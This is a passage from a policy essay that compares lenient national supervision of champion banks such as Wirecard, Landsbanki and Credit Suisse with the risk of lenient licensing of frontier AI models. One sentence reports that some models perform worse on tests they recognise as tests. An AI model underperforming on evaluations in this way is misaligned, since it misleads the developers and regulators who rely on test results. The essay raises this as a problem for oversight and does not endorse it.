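| Wirecard: BaFin, Germany | Press allegations from 2015; a law firm's report on suspect contracts from January 2019 | Investigate the company for misleading investors | Gaps in powers for the missed fraud; mild protection for the action against critics | Shareholders and creditors | Journalists and whistle-blowers, then auditors |
| Landsbanki: FME, Iceland | Large loans to connected borrowers; a guarantee fund too small to pay | Press for more capital; withhold the notice that opened the Dutch market | Lack of capacity until 2008, then protection mixed with fear of a collapse | Bondholders and other ordinary creditors, after British and Dutch schemes had repaid savers | Analysts, host supervisors and savers who withdrew |
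| Daiwa: Finance Ministry, Japan | The trader's confession, from 8 August 1995 | Tell the American regulators in confidence | None fits well; a habit of settling scandals privately, with some fear of a panic | The bank and its shareholders | The trader himself |
| Danske Bank: Danish FSA | Russian and Estonian warnings, from 2007 | Examine how head office controlled the branch | Lack of capacity and unclear legal duties | The bank, and the victims of any crimes behind the money | A whistle-blower, Estonian inspectors and the press |
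| Credit Suisse: FINMA, Switzerland | Hundreds of faults; subsidiaries overvalued by about USD 12 billion, from 2020 | Refuse, cap or end the capital relief | Legal caution and hope at first, fear of a collapse at the end | Shareholders, and some bondholders unless their lawsuit succeeds | Customers who withdrew their money |

### Outsiders, hosts and missing proof

No home supervisor in the table exposed its own champion's failure. Outsiders and insiders with a grievance or a guilty conscience did most of the exposing, and officials often had reasonable grounds for doubting them. Short sellers stood to profit if Wirecard fell, and the head of Rabobank, who warned Dutch savers about Landsbanki, ran a competing bank. But the people most willing to spend months investigating a firm usually stand to gain from its fall, so a supervisor that discounts them loses much of its early warning.

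Credit Suisse is a partial exception because its supervisor, FINMA, found many of the faults itself. FINMA completed fourteen enforcement proceedings against the bank and its staff from 2012 onward, eleven of which took place in 2018 or later. It was therefore punishing individual breaches more often in the same years that it was being generous about capital. A supervisor can be strict with a firm on one matter and lenient on another, which makes it hard to call a whole agency "captured".

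Host supervisors did badly in all three cases that centred on a foreign office, though for different reasons. According to Beck and colleagues, the hosts in the Icesave case had little information and even less power. American supervisors had ample power over Daiwa but did not know about the losses. Estonia's supervisor could inspect Danske's branch at any time, yet it approved of the branch's controls until 2014. Giving hosts more power would have helped most with Icesave, somewhat with Danske and hardly at all with Daiwa.

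The cases contain no proof that anyone deliberately protected a firm because it was a national champion. ESMA found a heightened risk that the finance ministry influenced BaFin, but no concrete evidence that it did. The Osaka court found too little evidence that Japan's ministry had ordered Daiwa to stay silent. Switzerland's government did weaken the rules for its big banks to keep them competitive, but that was a legislative choice made over FINMA's objections. Iceland comes closest, since its supervisor wrote letters supporting Landsbanki and its business minister took the bank's case to London.

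Iceland is also the case in which investigators had recordings of telephone calls, whereas ESMA never received a full list of the calls between BaFin and the ministry. Some of the difference between the Icelandic and German cases may therefore reflect the available records rather than the conduct. This explanation has limits, because the Swiss inquiry also saw internal files and did not find that FINMA had favoured Credit Suisse for being Swiss.

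### The selection problem

These five cases are famous because their failures became public. Nobody keeps a list of national champions whose home supervisors corrected them early, since newspapers have little to report when a bank quietly closes a bad business. Without such a list, we cannot tell from these cases how often home supervisors are biased.

A scandal is weak evidence that a supervisor is biased towards a domestic champion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 300 of 1,000 supervisors are biased, and scandals occur under 20% of them and 10% of the rest. Scandals would then occur under 60 biased supervisors and 70 unbiased ones, so a supervisor with a scandal would still more likely be unbiased.

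| | Supervisors | With a scandal | Without a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Unbiased | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **130** | **870** |

The chance that a supervisor with a scandal is biased is 60 ÷ 130, or 46%. That is up from 30% before the scandal, but the supervisor is still more likely to be unbiased. Collecting more scandals doesn't change that. If a researcher picked five supervisors from the 130, about 2.3 would be biased on average, and the researcher would learn nothing about the other 870.

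The answer depends on the assumed scandal rates. If scandals were five times as likely under biased supervisors (50% against 10%), one scandal would raise the probability of bias to 68%. But biased supervisors may also be better at keeping failures quiet. If their scandal rate were 20%, as in the table, but half of their scandals never came out, the visible rate would be 10% for both groups, and a scandal would be no evidence of bias. A clean record is also weak evidence of good supervision, because four-fifths of the biased supervisors in the table have no scandal.

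The details of a case can be better evidence of bias than the fact that it happened. Suppose that biased supervisors are three times as likely as unbiased ones to write to a foreign authority in support of their bank. Finding such a letter after a scandal would raise the odds that the supervisor was biased from 60:70 to 180:70, a probability of 72%. By this reasoning, the letters from Iceland's supervisor are better evidence of protection than the collapse of Landsbanki, and BaFin's complaint against two journalists is better evidence than the missing €1.9 billion.

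The American rotation study by Agarwal and colleagues and the German study by Haselmann and colleagues avoid the selection problem because nobody chose the banks for having failed, and most of the banks in both studies never had a scandal. Each study also measures leniency against a second supervisor or a second bank, whereas the case studies can only compare what a supervisor did with what critics later thought it should have done.

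Agarwal and colleagues have reason to think their estimate of the gap is too small, because banks tidied up their accounts shortly before the stricter federal examiners arrived. That would have made the federal ratings slightly more favorable than the banks deserved.

These studies are rigorous, but their samples are of limited use for judging how supervisors treat national champions. The American study covered only banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to Rehm, and the German one included much larger banks but covered just 43 in total. So the best evidence shows that supervisors close to a bank tend to be more lenient, while the evidence about champions in particular comes mostly from the cases.

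### Home authorities that acted firmly

Canada blocked two mergers between its national champions before anything had gone wrong. In 1998 Royal Bank of Canada agreed to merge with Bank of Montreal, and Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce agreed to merge with Toronto-Dominion. They were four of the country's five largest banks, and they argued that they had to grow to compete with foreign giants. The finance minister, Paul Martin, rejected both mergers that December. He said they would concentrate too much economic power, reduce competition and leave the government with fewer options if one of the merged banks got into trouble.

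A Swedish case is closer to Danske's. In February 2019 the Swedish broadcaster SVT reported suspicious payments through the Baltic business of Swedbank, one of the country's four big banks. Sweden's supervisor investigated alongside Estonia's, and in March 2020 it fined Swedbank SEK 4 billion (then roughly €360 million) and gave it a formal warning. It concluded that the bank had known about weaknesses in its Baltic controls without doing enough about them, and had withheld information from the investigators. Eleven months before the fine, the same supervisor had voted against finding that its Danish and Estonian colleagues broke the law over Danske. A supervisor can apparently be tough on its own country's bank and still be reluctant to condemn supervisors in neighbouring countries.

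Both cases offer only limited reassurance. Canadian customers and taxpayers would have borne most of the cost of the mergers, so Martin had a strong domestic reason to refuse. The Swedish supervisor acted after television had exposed the problem, when leniency would have been embarrassing, and American investigators were interested too. Still, the two decisions disprove the strongest form of the fear, that a home country never refuses a champion. These are only the firm decisions that happened to be public, and supervision that works early is probably much more common than the famous cases suggest, though nobody can say how common.

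### What makes leniency likelier for AI

A country has only a handful of frontier developers, and many countries have one or none. With so few applicants, the licensing authority can hardly treat any of them as routine, and outsiders can't build the kind of comparison that took 6,626 banks in the American study. Finance offers some evidence that concentration matters. Marques, Alves and Silva, in *Transnational banking supervision and resilience*, compared large banks that moved to European Central Bank supervision with similar banks that did not. The move seems to have made the banks more resilient, especially in countries where a few banks dominated the market and supervisors had wide discretion. This suggests that national supervision was weakest under those conditions, and a national AI authority would work under the same ones. But the result might also mean that a central supervisor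 is better at handling big, complicated banks.

Strategic rivalry adds a motive that was mostly absent from banking. A government might want a big bank for its jobs and taxes, but it may believe that advanced AI will decide military power. Abiri recounts that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that the ban's supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law.

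Abiri thinks this argument against regulation fails even if security is all that matters. A technological lead is worth sacrificing safety rules for only if it lasts, and by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is a good reason for a government to keep its safety rules, but it doesn't mean the government will. A small lead can also make officials more anxious to avoid even short delays, and their beliefs about the race will affect a licensing decision.

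The division of gains and losses between countries matters as well. Suppose that a new model will bring gains of 10 if it is safe and do harm of 1,000 if it is not. An authority that counted everyone's interests would approve it only if the chance of disaster, p, was low enough that

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 1,000

which means below about 1%. Now suppose that all the gains stay in the home country and four-fifths of the harm would fall abroad. The home authority compares 10 with 200, and it would approve the model at any risk up to about 4.8%. As in the bank model by Beck and colleagues, the mismatch causes the problem. If foreigners also received four-fifths of the gains, the home authority would compare 2 with 200 and return to the 1% threshold.

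Frontier developers sell to users worldwide, so a good part of the gains goes abroad. But their profits, taxes and military value go largely to the home country. The distortion probably lies between the two results, and nobody has the data to say where.

Banks also have an agreed measure of safety, the capital ratio. They have found ways to make it look better than it should, so regulators have had to add protections. Under the latest Basel rules, according to Mehta, a bank's own calculation of its risky assets may not be less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's own models give 50, the bank must use 72.5.

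Even so, the ratio made it possible to measure FINMA's leniency towards Credit Suisse. No comparable figure exists for how dangerous an AI model is. Mehta, who favours borrowing from bank regulation, concedes that AI capability has no balance sheet to audit and that no market continuously prices a developer's risk. An authority could therefore lower its standard from one model to the next without anyone being able to show it, and perhaps without realising it.

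The authority would also depend on the developer for most of what it knows. This was a weakness in all five firm cases, from Danske's assurances to Wirecard's forged bank confirmations. Mehta points out that outside evaluators often get less access to a model than the developer's own testers, and proposes discounting their hours accordingly. On his provisional scale, an hour of testing through the ordinary public interface counts for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals.

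Some models also perform worse on tests they recognise as tests. Bankers tidied up before inspections too, but their loans could not react to being examined. If a model underperforms in this way, even an honest developer may misinform the authority about what it can do.

### What makes leniency less likely

A dangerous AI model also threatens its home country. Most of Landsbanki's threatened savers were abroad, and most of Danske's suspicious money passed through Estonia, but an AI system that helps attackers break into computers can do so at home on the day of its release. In the example above, the home country's share of the harm is still twenty times its gain. Mehta adds that central banks can inject large amounts of money into the financial system when regulation fails, but nothing similar could undo the spread of an AI system outside human control.

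Exposure to losses restrains a government only if its officials believe in the danger, though. Iceland's treasury faced ruin if the banks failed, and some Icelandic officials said so in private, yet the supervisor kept arguing for Landsbanki. Knowing the country was exposed made officials more eager to keep the bank going. Governments may react differently to an unreleased AI model, because refusing to license it leaves things as they are.

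Fear of causing a collapse explains a good deal of supervisors' leniency towards Landsbanki and Credit Suisse, since a public rebuke can start a run on a bank. An AI developer has no depositors, and if an authority refused to license one new model, the company could go on selling its existing ones. This fear, one of the four explanations for lenient supervision, therefore largely disappears at the licensing stage. It could return later, once hospitals and governments rely on a model that the authority wants to withdraw.

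Competition between domestic developers should help too, at least in the United States and China. When one of several rivals fails a review, customers can move to another domestic company, so the country loses less than it would with a single champion. Competitors also understand each other's technology and have a strong incentive to report a dangerous product, though the authority would have to separate useful reports from self-serving ones, as with short sellers. France would benefit much less because Mistral has no comparable domestic rival.

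When a country has several rival firms, its supervisor can also favour one over another, as with Credit Suisse and UBS. An AI authority might be strict with a company that had quarrelled with the government and lenient with one that had not. To observers abroad, its treatment of the first company would look like firm supervision.

Finally, security agencies have their own reasons to stop a model, because they worry more about hackers and foreign spies than about a company's share price. They also have sources of information besides the developer. No agency played this role in the bank cases, though American prosecutors, who cared little about the prestige of Daiwa or Danske, came closest. Washington's brief restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that security concerns can override the wish to promote a domestic company.

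But security agencies protect their own country, and might not worry about a model that mainly endangered foreigners. They may also want to use the most capable models themselves. Mehta warns of an abuse opposite to capture, in which the authority uses its powers to force developers to cooperate with intelligence services or to punish developers who are out of political favour. Involving a security agency makes rubber-stamping less likely, but partly by introducing the risk of this abuse.

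Rivalry, secrecy and the lack of a measure make AI look worse than banking, while the home country's own exposure to the danger makes it look better. Leniency seems least likely where a model could plainly be used against the home country's computers, and most likely where the harm is slow, disputed or mostly foreign.

### One approval or years of supervision

The financial evidence is mainly about supervision after a firm has its licence. Examiners gave more lenient ratings, Denmark's supervisor accepted assurances for years, and FINMA repeated its requests in annual letters. The fear that AI regulators will rubber-stamp a new model is narrower, because it concerns a single decision.

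None of the statistical studies tests this directly, because none counts applications and refusals. The German study comes closest, because supervisors had to approve the banks' risk models. But Haselmann and colleagues measured what the approved models produced, not how many models supervisors rejected or how carefully supervisors read the applications.

The cases include a few individual decisions, which show no consistent pattern. Iceland's supervisor had misgivings about Landsbanki's new owners and deliberated for a long time before approving them, but it forwarded the bank's Dutch notice within eleven days. Denmark's supervisor vouched for Danske to the Federal Reserve without thorough checks. Canada refused both mergers. Four decisions are too few to establish a rate, but they do show that a deliberate review can still produce a weak result.

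A single approval may be harder to fudge than years of supervision, because it has a date and a signature, and somebody has to defend it if the model does harm. Officials making one decision also have less time to form the long relationships in which they come to see a firm's problems as the firm does.

An approval, however, concentrates the pressure on one moment. By then the developer has spent heavily on training, its investors expect a release, and a foreign rival may be about to launch. An examiner who rates a bank too generously can correct the rating the next year, but an authority that approves a model for public download cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

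The distinction between licensing and continuous supervision may also fade in practice. AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, by Mehta's estimate, while credit cycles take years. An authority that had to license each new version from the same three or four companies would soon know their staff, reuse their earlier test results and hesitate to reject what it had accepted in the last version. That would in effect be continuous supervision, so the financial evidence would apply much more directly. A licence granted once for a whole class of models would be further from what the bank studies measured.

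### Which safeguards the cases support

A more distant examiner is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, from both the American and the German study, but it has drawbacks. Besides the fall in lending, Haselmann and colleagues found that default estimates became about 6% less spread out at banks that moved to ECB supervision, compared with those that stayed under German supervision. A well-informed supervisor would make the estimates more spread out, with very low ones for good borrowers and very high ones for bad borrowers.

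Risk also moved to smaller banks under national supervision, which held almost all of the risky corporate bonds in the German data after the change. A strict international examiner for the biggest AI developers might likewise push dangerous work towards smaller companies that it did not cover.

Theory offers a reason to keep local supervisors involved. In the model in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard, 2013), local supervisors are more lenient than a central one because they ignore some of the harm to other countries. But banks hide less from a lenient supervisor, so the best arrangement can combine local and central supervision, with more weight on the central supervisor when more of the harm crosses borders. Much of the harm from AI could cross borders, which favours a strong international element in its supervision.

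The combination can also weaken supervision. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* models a central agency that makes the decisions but relies on local supervisors to collect the information. In the model, local supervisors inspect more carefully and banks take less risk when the central agency and local supervisors have similar goals, but the reverse happens when they disagree strongly. An international AI body that set strict standards but left all the testing to reluctant national agencies could end up with less information than those agencies had gathered before.

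Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, shows that having a second supervisor is not enough. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision was its main supervisor, and the FDIC also oversaw it because it insured the deposits. A congressional investigation cited by Agarwal and colleagues attributed the delay in dealing with the bank largely to inconsistent oversight by the two agencies. A distant examiner needs the right to act on its own judgment, and preferably a fixed trigger for doing so.

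Host countries' control over market access has a mixed record. The United States expelled Daiwa and Estonia expelled Danske's branch, but only after the damage was done. EU Reporter reported the Estonian order in February 2019, three years after the branch had closed the business that caused the scandal.

Beck and colleagues point out that a host supervising a local subsidiary will tend to be too strict, because the profits go to a foreign parent while the host country bears the costs of failure. If the home and host authorities must both approve a product, the stricter one prevails. That may be acceptable for a dangerous AI model but wasteful for a useful one. A small country that depends on a foreign model might still not dare to refuse it.

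Control over market access is also less useful against AI than against banks. Landsbanki could not take deposits from Dutch savers without operating in the Netherlands, but an attacker can use a model against Dutch computers from anywhere, whether or not the developer sells it there. Hosts could keep a bad product from their customers but could not protect their population from other people's use of it. Refusing imports from a whole country, or chip exports to it, as Trager and colleagues propose, would put pressure on its government in a way that expelling a single firm does not.

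There is more direct evidence for publishing findings. A 1989 American law required bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. The change was greater in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that publicity itself influenced the regulators. The savings-and-loan crisis coincided with the change, but the results held when the researchers tried to account for it.

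Publishing the orders had side effects. They came to rely more on standard phrases and were harder to read, uninsured depositors withdrew money from the banks named, and weak banks failed faster even though capital ratios and asset quality improved. For AI, the drift towards standard phrases is a greater worry than the withdrawals, since bad publicity would not empty a developer's accounts overnight. Credit Suisse's quarterly disclosures of its capital relief were no easier to interpret than the orders. To be useful, a published AI assessment would have to give the standard, the result and the reasons for any exception, leave out details that would help an attacker, and treat domestic and foreign models alike.

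Review by fellow regulators works worst, at least when they have to reach a verdict. Members with a conflict of interest took part in the EBA's vote on Danske. Malta's member had also voted despite such a conflict in the Pilatus Bank case, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman welcomes transparency step by European Banking Authority* (2022). A supervisor under review can also appeal to its colleagues' fear of being next. On the day of the Estonian order, the chairman of Estonia's supervisor said he was sure that the EBA would put supervisors in similar cases elsewhere through the same process.

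The peer review of BaFin was much better. It did not have to decide whether anyone had broken the law and took only a little over four months, but it came after Wirecard had collapsed. ESMA had already reviewed the German authorities on some of the same guidelines in 2017, when doubts about Wirecard were public, and three more years passed before anyone established that the money was missing.

An international AI organisation that certified national regulators would face a more severe version of the EBA's problem, because a country that lost certification could lose access to chips or markets. Governments would lobby hard, and each would know that its own regulator would also be reviewed. Other national regulators could still investigate the facts, as they did for ESMA, but the decision would be safer with people who do not represent national authorities, as the EU has arranged for its new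 anti-money-laundering agency.
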